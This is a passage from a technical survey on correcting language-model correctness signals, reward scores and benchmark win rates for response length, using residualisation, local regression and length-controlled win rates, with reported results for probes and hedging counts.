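|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 | wrong |
| 200 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 300 | 3 | 3.9 | −0.9 | right |
| 400 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 | right |

The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. It has the higher residual in only one pair, which gives an AUROC of 0.25. The score looked informative because it rose with length and the right answers happened to be long.

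With several features, the prediction becomes $\hat s = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$, and all the features should go into one regression. If an analyst removes length first and then step count from the residual, the second subtraction can make the result correlate with length again, because step count rises with length.

### Score, label or both

An analyst can residualise the score, the correctness label or both. Suppose that a score has a correlation of 0.40 with correctness and −0.60 with length, and that correctness has a correlation of −0.50 with length. If length were the only link between score and correctness, their correlation would be $(-0.60)(-0.50) = 0.30$. The observed value is only 0.10 higher. Residualising both variables gives the partial correlation,

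$$r_{sy\cdot x} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sx}\,r_{yx}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sx}^2)(1-r_{yx}^2)}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.64 \cdot 0.75}} \approx 0.144,$$

where $y$ is correctness. The explained variance falls from 16% to about 2%.

Residualising only one of the two variables gives a semi-partial correlation. The numerator is still 0.10, but the denominator contains only one of the two factors.

| Residualised | Correlation | Squared | What the square measures |
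|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 16.0% | Variation in correctness that the score explains |
| Score | 0.125 | 1.6% | Variation in correctness that the score explains beyond length |
| Label | 0.115 | 1.3% | Variation in the score that correctness explains beyond length |
| Both | 0.144 | 2.1% | Share of the variation in correctness left over by length that the score explains |

Residualising only the score suits a developer who wants to use the corrected score, since the correction doesn't change which answers are right. It is also the only version that works with AUROC, which needs binary labels. Residualising only the label measures how well the unadjusted score tracks the part of correctness that length does not predict. The variation due to length stays in the score and acts as noise. Residualising both comes closest to measuring how strongly score and correctness are associated among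 responses of the same length.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem implies that regressing the correctness label on score and length together gives the same coefficient for score as regressing the residualised label on the residualised score. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, this slope is $0.10/0.64$, or about 0.156. Using the original label with the residualised score gives the same slope, because the residualised score has no linear relation to length. Using the original score with the residualised label gives 0.10, which is too low.

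The theorem covers any number of controls, so it also applies to comparisons within questions. Subtracting each question's average, as Feng and colleagues did with length and correctness, is the same as residualising on a separate indicator for each question. To control for both question and length, an analyst can subtract the question averages from score, length and label, then residualise the score and label on length.

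Controlling for length can also strengthen a signal. A score might have no correlation with correctness because it favours long answers, which are more often wrong. If the score's correlation with length is 0.60 and length's correlation with correctness is −0.50, the partial correlation between the score and correctness, controlling for length, is 0.43.

The change in a correlation after controlling for length needs an error estimate, as do the correlations themselves. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares judge models with human raters, reports the raw correlation, the partial correlation controlling for length, and the difference between them. It calculates confidence intervals for all three from 5,000 random resamples of the responses. When a test contains several answers to each question, the resampling should draw whole questions, as Althoubi does, because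 answers to the same question resemble each other.

### Curves, bins and matched pairs

A regression that is linear in token count assumes that 500 extra tokens matter as much in a short answer as in a very long one. When lengths span a wide range, log length is often more suitable because it treats an increase from 500 to 1,000 tokens the same as one from 5,000 to 10,000. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses log length to correct indicators of reasoning that also responded to mere verbosity.

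Another option is to replace scores and lengths with their ranks before fitting the line. This limits the influence of extreme values and works for any relation that steadily rises or falls. It does not help when accuracy peaks at an intermediate length.

Local smoothing can fit such shapes because it estimates the usual score separately around each length. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a binned form of smoothing instead of a fixed curve, such as a line or a parabola, because the shape of the relation between length and score was hard to predict. But the estimates become unreliable at lengths with few responses.

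Because correctness has only two values, many analysts prefer logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. With several answers per question, the model can also include a baseline $u_q$ for each question $q$, called a random intercept:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 x + u_q.$$

If $\beta_1$ is 0.5, a one-point increase in score multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.65 for the same question and length. This model usually assumes that the baselines are unrelated to score and length, which is doubtful when hard questions get long answers. Adding each question's average score and average length as predictors largely solves the problem.

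Feng and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model of this form but include only one metric at a time, so their results do not show how much the failed-step fraction adds when length is also included.

An analyst can avoid choosing a curve for the effect of length by dividing responses into length bins and calculating the AUROC within each bin. Fixed boundaries often leave some bins almost empty, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) adapts the boundaries to each dataset. Length still varies within each bin, especially the one with the longest responses.

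A stricter method is to pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question only if their lengths are close, then count how often the right one scores higher. *MeditronFO* (2026) applies this idea to a judge model's preferences between medical language models. When answers differed by no more than 20% in length, its model won 56.9% of comparisons with a rival under one judge, close to the 58.8% for all pairs, so length explained little of that result.

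Matching made a larger difference in other comparisons, between fine-tuned models and the models they came from. One model's win rate fell from 75.3% on all questions to 59.5% on those where the two answers were of similar length. But for four models, only 6 to 50 questions had such answers. The margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 14 points with 50 pairs and about 40 points with 6. Matching also drops the questions whose answers differ in length, and those that remain may be easier or more routine.

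### Why dividing by length is different

Dividing a score by length removes its trend with length only if the total is proportional to length. Suppose an answer's total uncertainty is usually 5 units, mostly from deciding how to begin, plus 0.1 for each token. A 10-token answer then has a total of 6, or 0.6 per token, and a 100-token answer has a total of 15, or 0.15 per token. The longer answer looks far more certain per token, but both totals are exactly what is usual for their length, so residualising gives both answers a score of 0.

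*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* found this reversal in real scores. When Llama 3.1 8B translated Czech into English, the summed uncertainty of its translations rose with length (slope 0.467 in normalised units), while average token entropy fell (slope −0.083). The average depended much less on length than the sum did, but it favoured long answers instead of short ones.

### Removing the trend from confidence scores

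*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* fits a straight line to uncertainty scores and lengths in a training set, then subtracts the line's prediction from the scores of new answers. Suppose the line is $\hat u = 1 + 0.2L$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. A 20-token translation with an uncertainty of 6 gets a corrected score of 1, and a 50-token translation with an uncertainty of 10 gets −1, so the longer translation now counts as more certain.

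This is enough for translation, where the length of the output depends mainly on the length of the input and has little to do with quality. For summaries and maths problems, quality does vary with length, so the method fits a second line, $\hat q$, that predicts quality from length. The corrected uncertainty is

$$u - \hat u - \hat q.$$

If longer answers are usually worse, $\hat q$ falls with length, and subtracting it raises the uncertainty scores of long answers again. Fitting this line requires correctness labels or another measure of quality, but only for the training set. The formula combines the two trends directly, so quality and uncertainty must be on comparable scales.

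The researchers measured success by the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how much average quality improves when a program discards the most uncertain answers. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in the ideal order. The table shows the average gains from the correction, with translation quality measured by the COMET model.

| Uncertainty measure | Translation | Summaries | Grade-school maths |
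|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Similarity among samples | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The results for maths make sense given how accuracy and uncertainty changed with length. Accuracy fell as answers got longer. Uncertainty based on sequence probability already rose with length, so the correction replaced a useful trend with a similar one. Perplexity and mean token entropy, both averages over tokens, fell with length, and the correction reversed that trend.

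Part of the gain for maths therefore comes from length, since $\hat q$ depends only on length. The corrected score may be better for deciding which answers to check, but its gain does not show that the token probabilities contain more information than length does. Testing that would require using the residual $u - \hat u$ without the quality term.

The paper warns that a linear fit may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in different phases of a solution. Its maths test used short grade-school solutions, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, including abandoned attempts and checks. One slope is unlikely to describe the whole output.

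### Local regression on rewards

A reward model's bias towards long answers may also vary with length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction that needs no retraining or labels. It treats each reward as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length, and estimates the bias from the average reward of responses of similar length.

They do this with LOWESS, a standard smoothing method. For each response, LOWESS takes a fixed share of the data, the responses closest in length, and fits a straight line to their rewards as a function of length. Closer responses get more weight. A response half as far away as the most distant one selected gets a weight of 0.67, and one 90% as far away gets 0.02. The line's value at the original response's own length is the estimated bias. LOWESS then repeats the fit, giving less weight to responses whose rewards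 were far from these estimates.

For two responses with reward margin $\Delta$ and estimated biases $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$, the corrected margin is

$$\Delta^* = \Delta - \gamma\,(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2).$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the whole estimated bias. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2.1 and 1.4, while typical rewards at their lengths are 1.9 and 1.0. Subtracting the typical rewards changes the margin from 0.7 to −0.2, so the preference reverses.

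Local regression reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.209, because the same penalty was too strong for some models and too weak for others. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 to 3.0 points with local regression alone, depending on how much data each local fit used, and by 3.11 when the researchers applied the fixed penalty first. The method reversed few preferences for models that already had little length bias.

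The corrected rewards also worked better for choosing training data. In four combinations of language model and reward model, the length-controlled win rate after training was about 7 to 10 points higher than with the original rewards, and responses were 15% to 24% shorter.

The method assumes that, on average, true quality is unrelated to length. RewardBench violates this assumption, because always choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time. Accuracy there was highest with $\gamma = 1.4$, which goes beyond removing the preference for length and favours shorter answers, so the best setting evidently used length as a clue. On competition maths, where shortness alone predicts correctness well, removing the whole length trend would discard useful information.

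### Length-controlled win rates

A different regression corrects the scores of whole models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Originally, a model could win more often just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

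$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right).$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ describe the general quality of the model and the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their responses, and $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation. The last term accounts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so further increases in the length difference have less and less effect.

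After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose that $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The model's predicted chance of winning is 69% with the length term and 55% without it.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. They compared their regression with two alternatives, dividing the win rate by a function of length and averaging the win rates for longer and shorter responses, which is a simple form of binning. They judged each method by its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and by how much the win rate varied between prompts.

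| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across prompts | Points gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging longer and shorter | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so the lower variation across prompts is better evidence.

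The last column concerns a way of cheating in which a developer cuts a model's bad responses to a few characters and leaves the good ones alone. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a much higher win rate at equal length. For one set of GPT-4 responses, this raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes losses to the model's quality first, reduced it to 12.2%. Reasoning data can contain a similar pattern without any cheating, for example if solutions that lack crucial steps are nearly all short.

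Both 2024 methods have successors in current use. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by the length-controlled win rate, and notes that the adjustment changes no individual verdict. The adjustment therefore cannot be used to choose among several answers to a question, whereas a corrected reward can. Arena-Hard-v2, a similar benchmark, includes length in the regression that turns pairwise verdicts into scores. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), this lowered one model's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30 with the same responses and verdicts. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) uses a length-controlled logistic regression to estimate how much other features of a response affect a judge's preference.

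A newer approach estimates the effect of length from an experiment. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. Longer answers scored higher, and the researchers used the slope of score against length to adjust the scores of ten models. On real-world scenarios, the top three kept their order, and the leader's score fell from 0.447 to 0.424.

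The same models answer the same questions at each length, so question difficulty and model ability cannot explain the slope. But a request for detail can add content as well as words, and the other eight models might respond differently. The researchers describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length.

### Wrong curves

If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, the residual still depends on the feature. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that, on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy is highest when the reasoning is about as long as the average correct solution or slightly shorter. A straight line fitted to this hump-shaped relationship can have a slope of zero. Residualising would then change nothing, and a score that detects unusual lengths would still look like a correctness signal.

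Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how much the choice of length correction can matter. They measured how directly a model's hidden states move from the start to the end of its reasoning, and correlated this with problem difficulty after correcting for length in four ways. Residualising on $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, and on $1/\sqrt N$ gave similar results across models, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But the rank correlation between the $\log N$ results and those from a fit with both variables in logs was −0.003, and with those from length bins it was −0.62. The gap between reasoning models and ordinary models on programming problems appeared with all four corrections, though its size varied.

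The remedy is to try several curves and examine the residuals. Least squares guarantees zero linear correlation between the residual and the feature on the data used for the fit, whatever the true shape, so that zero is not evidence that the curve is right. Rank correlations and average residuals within length bins can show what the curve missed. When Gjølbye and colleagues checked rank correlations after the $\log N$ correction, directness had little remaining correlation with length, but a measure of how unevenly the path bends was still moderately correlated with it.

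### Corrections that leak

Fitting the correction on test data is also risky, especially when the correction uses correctness labels. The effect is small with thousands of responses and one slope, but a flexible curve or a long list of features can overfit the test set. The usual solution is to fit the correction on separate questions, so that no question has responses in both the fitting set and the test set. Huang and colleagues fitted their curves to the same responses they evaluated. They used no labels, so the curves could not encode which answers were right, but each response's corrected reward depended on the other responses in the set. They found that a few hundred responses are enough for the fit, so a developer could estimate the curve on separate data.

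Using linear regression to remove a confound from each input feature can add information about the confound instead, and using separate data does not prevent this. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) found this in some cases when training a nonlinear classifier on the residuals, using data on topics such as banking and health.

Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.30 in short responses and 0.31 in long ones. Subtracting each group's average leaves −0.30 or 0.70 for short responses and −0.31 or 0.69 for long ones. The feature was almost unrelated to length before, but now each value shows whether the response was short or long, and a decision tree can use differences this small.

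In an extreme test, Hamdan and colleagues used the label itself as the confound. A decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after they had supposedly removed the confound from the features. The AUROC was also 0.98 when they shuffled the features before the removal, which should have left nothing to learn. Weaker confounds also leaked into the features in some datasets, but to a smaller extent.

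The same could happen to a nonlinear probe trained on residualised hidden states. Training the probe first and then residualising its single output score avoids this problem. If the hidden states themselves need correcting, one check is to shuffle them before the correction. The probe should then do no better than chance unless the correction leaks. This check missed the leak in one of the simulations, so the researchers also trained a model on only the part of the features that the confound predicts. If this part predicts the label better than the original features do, the correction is leaking.

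### Noisy and overlapping controls

Token counts are exact, but word overlap only roughly measures similarity to a reference solution, and difficulty ratings only roughly measure difficulty. Controlling for a noisy measurement removes only part of the confound.

Suppose that difficulty explains the whole relation between a score and correctness. Difficulty correlates at −0.60 with the score and −0.50 with correctness, so the score and correctness correlate at 0.30. Controlling for an exact measure of difficulty would reduce this correlation to 0. If 30% of the variance in the difficulty ratings is noise, the partial correlation is still about 0.115. With 10,000 independent responses, this would almost certainly be significant in a standard test, even though the score is related to correctness only through difficulty.

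A larger sample makes the problem worse because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found false-positive rates approaching 100% in some cases with large samples and moderately reliable measurements. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error along with the relations between the variables. For difficulty, a simpler solution is to compare several answers to the same question instead of relying on ratings.

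Controls can also be correlated with each other. If token count and step count have a correlation of 0.95, the regression can barely separate their effects, and the standard errors of their coefficients are about 3.2 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. The combined prediction stays reliable, so the residual is usually fine. Analysts should report how much the two features explain together and not interpret their separate coefficients.

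Overlap between the score and a control is more serious. If a score correlates at 0.95 with length, residualisation leaves only about 10% of its variance. A test on this remainder may find no relation to correctness simply because so little variation is left. The confidence interval shows how large a relation the test could have missed.

### Removing real signal

Residualising on length removes everything correlated with length, including real information about the reasoning, a problem called over-control. For example, a probe might detect failed attempts, which make a solution both longer and more likely to be wrong. Its scores could have the same correlations as in the earlier example, 0.40 with correctness and −0.60 with length. The partial correlation of 0.144 would then greatly understate what the probe detects, though it would be a fair summary if the probe had learned little beyond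 recognising long answers.

Neither the correlations nor the statistical test can distinguish these cases. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a paper on health research, points out that the test is the same whether a third variable causes the other two or is a step between them.

Experiments can help decide how much of a score's dependence on length to remove. Feng and colleagues deleted failed branches, and their results suggest that length is partly a sign of real trouble in the reasoning. But if harmless padding changes a score, that part of the score's dependence on length is safe to remove.

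Correcting for length with correctness held fixed is a compromise. The analyst regresses the score on length and correctness together,

$$\hat s = a + bx + cy,$$

and subtracts only $bx$. The slope $b$ then describes how the score changes with length among right answers and among wrong answers, so it does not include the part of the trend that arises because wrong answers are longer. In the worked example, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1, $b$ is −0.53 instead of −0.60, and the corrected score has a correlation of 0.166 with correctness, compared with 0.125 after full residualisation. Fitting $b$ requires labels from separate questions, but applying it to new answers does not.

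This compromise still removes some real information if length reflects the quality of the reasoning in ways that the right-or-wrong label misses. For example, a score may mark down a solution that reaches the right answer after several failed attempts, and the correction would remove part of that penalty. Labels for individual steps would allow a finer correction if they do not depend on length.

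## What is left of correctness signals after the controls

Some correctness signals disappear when researchers control for length, while others keep most of their accuracy. Judging such a result requires the signal's AUROC before and after the control, and the AUROC of the surface feature alone. If the feature alone scores close to 0.5, it barely predicts correctness, so controlling for it is a weak test of the signal.

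### Signals that disappear

Reasoning models often write hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", and Althoubi treated a low count of these words as a sign of correctness. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.868 for response length alone. Residualising the count on length, using ranks instead of raw values, lowered its AUROC to 0.474.

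An AUROC slightly below 0.5 is not good evidence that hedging indicates a correct response, because the difference from 0.5 could easily be chance. Only about 170 of the model's 4,000 responses were wrong, and many of those were answers to the same few problems.

Althoubi also divided the hedging-word count by length, which lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611. The remaining 0.111 above chance may still come from length if long traces contain more hedging words per token.

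For Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC of the hedging count fell from 0.467 to 0.148. At face value, a near-chance signal became a strong one that predicted in the wrong direction. The arithmetic of residualisation may explain this. If most of the model's responses contain no hedging words, their scores tie. The fitted line predicts slightly more hedging in longer responses, so subtracting it breaks the ties and makes the longest responses seem to hedge least for their length.

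The residual would then rank most responses from longest to shortest. Shortness has an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would have 0.107, not far from 0.148. Counting the ties before the correction would test this conjecture. Ties are less likely to matter for Qwen3-8B, whose traces averaged about 5,300 tokens, compared with 860 for Gemma-3-12B.

The drop to 0.474 shows that the hedging count did not help predict correctness for Qwen3-8B after controlling for length. It does not show why hedging and length are correlated. A model that writes "wait" may start another check, which makes the response longer. If so, hedging causes the extra length, and controlling for length also removes the effect of hedging.

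Althoubi fitted a linear selector, which predicts correctness from a weighted sum of six signals. The weight on hedging was close to zero for most models, supposedly because the selector already included length. But for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the weight on length was also close to zero, at −0.015. Agreement among the eight sampled answers had a weight of 1.018 and a probe had 0.776, and with those two available the selector needed neither length nor hedging.

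A length control also changed the results of a score for hidden reasoning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* tests whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning without being told to. The score is not a correctness signal, but the study includes tasks on which it should be about zero, and correctness studies often lack such tasks.

Two versions of Qwen3-4B answered each question under three prompts: one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one asked for only the answer, and a neutral one gave no instruction about reasoning. Six features describe the behaviour under each prompt, including the average entropy of the output and how often paraphrases of the question led to the same answer. The score is the neutral behaviour's distance from the answer-only behaviour minus its distance from the step-by-step behaviour. If these distances are 3.0 and 1.8, the score is 1.2,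 and the neutral behaviour is closer to step-by-step reasoning.

The control tasks were single multiplications such as 8 × 6 and simple facts such as the number of US states, neither of which needs several steps. Two models, two tasks and two software systems for running the models gave eight combinations, and the score was significantly positive in five of them. After the researchers regressed log length out of every feature, only one was still significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest change was on factual questions, where the score fell from 1.903 to 0.131. On grade-school maths, the scores ranged from 1.40 to 2.37 before the length control and from 1.41 to 1.87 after it.

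The control tasks make this more convincing than a before-and-after figure alone, because they show that the unadjusted score can be high without any multi-step reasoning. However, all eight adjusted scores on these tasks were positive, averaging 0.28. With 50 questions per combination, a non-significant result does not show that the true score is zero.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the regression also had to adjust for length across a range with no data, so the adjustment relies on the fitted line being right there. Answer-only responses had 5 or 6 tokens, while median lengths for the other prompts were between 220 and 1,908, and every answer-only response was shorter than every response to the other prompts. On these questions, the ordinary model's score fell from 2.174 to 0.291 on one system and from 0.863 to −0.149 on the other. The reasoning model kept a score of about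 0.73 on both, mostly because of a single feature, the trend in entropy over the response.

### Signals that survive

Agreement among sampled answers keeps much more of its predictive power after the controls than hedging does. For Qwen3-32B without thinking on MMLU-Pro, Althoubi reports an AUROC of 0.868 before residualisation and 0.820 after. Length is a weaker predictor on multiple-choice questions, so this was an easier test than the one on MATH-500.

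Other signals added little predictive value beyond agreement among sampled answers. The six-signal selector's average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone on the four benchmarks it was not fitted on. A signal can therefore still predict correctness after controlling for length, yet be redundant once a developer has sampled several answers.

For Qwen3-8B, the selector's weight on the log-probability of the answer tokens changed sign, from 0.129 with thinking off to −0.176 with thinking on. This weight measures only what log-probability adds to the other five signals, so it can be negative even if confident answers are more often right overall. It therefore doesn't establish Althoubi's conclusion that a confident answer predicts an error when the model reasons. Each weight also comes from a single fit without an error estimate.

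A probe that predicts whether code will work kept most of its signal after the controls. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which checks solutions by running tests. The model solved 178 of the tasks on its first attempt. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether that attempt would pass.

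Prompt length is an obvious confound, since harder tasks may have longer descriptions. Di Cicco residualised each of the hidden state's 2,560 dimensions on the number of prompt tokens, fitting the regressions on the training tasks only. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so it kept about 90% of its advantage over chance. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657.

Because the probe is linear, it avoids the leak that Hamdan and colleagues found with nonlinear classifiers. A straight-line correction for length doesn't remove a curved relation between length and success, so the probe could still have used one. But there was evidently little curvature to use, since a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network trained on prompt length scored between 0.642 and 0.657, no better than the simple baseline.

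The paper's margins of ±0.008 before the control and ±0.010 after it are for the average over 50 random splits of the same tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.04, still far smaller than the 0.185 gap between the residualised probe and the baseline.

The remaining signal probably reflects how difficult a task is for this model. A probe that reads only the prompt must give all answers to the same task the same score, so it cannot choose among best-of-N candidates. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and a baseline using those labels would be a harder test than prompt length.

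Solution length is another uncontrolled feature. Di Cicco limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so attempts at tasks that need a longer program are bound to fail. A hidden state that encodes roughly how much code a task requires would predict these failures, even if it held no information about whether the code would be right.

The baseline depends on the labels as well as the tasks. An earlier version of the paper used the same model and the same 444 tasks, but only 15.8% of first attempts passed, compared with 40.1% in the current version. With those earlier labels, prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.754.

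That version also contained a signal that did not survive the controls. Di Cicco measured how the hidden state shifted between a failed attempt and a repair, and compared the average shift for 128 successful repairs with that for 108 failed ones. The difference had a magnitude of 9.76 and pointed in similar directions in separate halves of the data. But successful repairs tended to follow shorter failed programs, and their prompts had grown less. Residualising on program length, prompt growth and error type reduced the magnitude to 3.72, which was no longer statistically significant, and the halves hardly agreed. The current version drops the analysis because only 14 first repairs succeeded.

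### When a control reverses the sign

Gjølbye and colleagues studied the path that a model's hidden states take during reasoning. Their main measure, directness, is the distance between the start and end of the path divided by the distance travelled. A path of ten steps of length 1 that ends 4 units from its start has a directness of 0.4.

Length affects this measure mechanically. In a random walk with $N$ steps of length 1, the distance from the start grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, so directness is about

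$$\frac{\sqrt N}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

That gives 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Hard problems lead to longer reasoning, so their paths would look less direct even if the model worked on every problem the same way.

The researchers compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on 500 problems in each of three fields. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. For the reasoning models on Codeforces programming problems, the median correlation between directness and difficulty was −0.73. After they residualised directness on log length, the correlation was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the ordinary models.

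An invented example shows how the sign can reverse. Suppose that directness has a correlation of −0.95 with length, and difficulty has one of 0.85. Length alone would then produce a correlation of −0.81 between directness and difficulty. The observed −0.73 is weaker than that, so the remainder is positive:

$$\frac{-0.73 - (-0.95)(0.85)}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} \approx 0.25.$$

In this example, the residual contains only about 10% of the original variance in directness. Slight changes to the fitted curve can change such a small remainder considerably, which may be why the four corrections compared in the previous section ranked the models so differently. A second measure, how unevenly the path bends, was meant to be more robust, but its median correlation with difficulty for reasoning models on Codeforces ranged from −0.50 to −0.02, depending on the correction.

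The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones did not carry over well to other fields. On mathematics, the corrected correlation was +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for ordinary ones. On satisfiability puzzles, it was similar for both, at +0.26 and +0.24 respectively.

These correlations are with problem difficulty rather than correctness. On Codeforces, corrected paths were more direct for harder problems among both right and wrong solutions, though the relation was weaker among the wrong ones. Directness may therefore help researchers study how models adapt to difficulty, but Gjølbye and colleagues do not regard it as a direct measure of reasoning quality.

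### Small gains over a strong baseline

A probe can also beat a baseline by so little that reading the hidden states hardly seems worthwhile. The confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues had an AUROC only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the classifier that used eleven text features. Both gains were reliably above zero, but they were below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as evidence that a probe used information from the hidden states.

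Adding the probe's score to the eleven features reliably raised the AUROC, so the probe contributed some information beyond them. The probe would have looked better if compared only with a logistic regression on the same features, which did worse than the gradient-boosted classifier.

This baseline was much stronger than the code probe's, which used only the number of prompt tokens, so the smaller gain does not mean that the confidence probe is worse. Some of the eleven features, such as the frequency of backtracking, may also reflect real problems in the reasoning. A probe that does no better than these features could be detecting the same problems less efficiently.

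Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether the probe misses some kinds of failure more often than others. They counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of the wrong solutions that became unrecoverable partway through, but 47% of those from which the model could still have reached the right answer.

These two groups differ in other ways, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression with four controls: the best estimated chance of success from the start, the length of the trace, the position of the answer and the difficulty of the problem. With these controls, the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 12.5 (95% interval 10.4 to 14.3). For the 4B model, the controlled gap was 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth counting.

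The gap that remained after the controls is only weak evidence of what the hidden states contain. The 8B confidence probe scored a randomly chosen unrecoverable solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same hidden states but partly on the success rates of sampled continuations, did so only 40% of the time. Their training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. Either way, a control applied to one probe's score is a test of that probe and can't show what another could learn from the same states.

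A third classifier was meant to separate solutions that were hopeless from the start from those that went wrong partway. It beat the strongest baseline that didn't use hidden states by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. Only the 8B result exceeds the 0.05 margin, but the uncertainty range around each result includes 0.05, so the two are practically the same.

### The figures side by side

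Values in the table are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. Scores for hidden reasoning are differences between distances, and those for directness are median correlations with difficulty in reasoning models.

| Signal | Before control | After control | Surface features alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.807 | 0.474 | 0.868 (response length) | Althoubi |
| Agreement, Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 0.868 | 0.820 | 0.52 to 0.80 (response length, multiple choice, all models) | Althoubi |
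| Hidden reasoning, control tasks (average) | 0.76 | 0.28 | none | *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* |
| Hidden reasoning, grade-school maths | 1.40 to 2.37 | 1.41 to 1.87 | none | *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* |
| Code probe, Qwen3-4B | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.657 (prompt length) | Di Cicco |
| Directness, Codeforces (correlation) | −0.73 | +0.41 | none | Gjølbye and colleagues |
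| Confidence probe, 4B and 8B | 0.81 | gain of 0.03 and 0.04 over the text features | 0.78 and 0.77 (eleven text features) | Subhnil and colleagues |

The signals that hold up best after the controls were also tested against weaker length baselines. Length already predicted correctness better than hedging did, so hedging had to add to a stronger predictor, while the code probe was far more predictive than prompt length from the start. None of the AUROCs in the table compares several answers to the same question, so question difficulty may account for much of the remaining signal in any row.

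### Changing the length directly

Regression compares responses that differ in length and usually in many other ways. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* notes that if a neutral prompt causes hidden reasoning, and that reasoning causes longer output, adjusting for length removes part of the effect the score is meant to detect. The paper concludes that only an experiment that changes length directly could distinguish this case from confounding.

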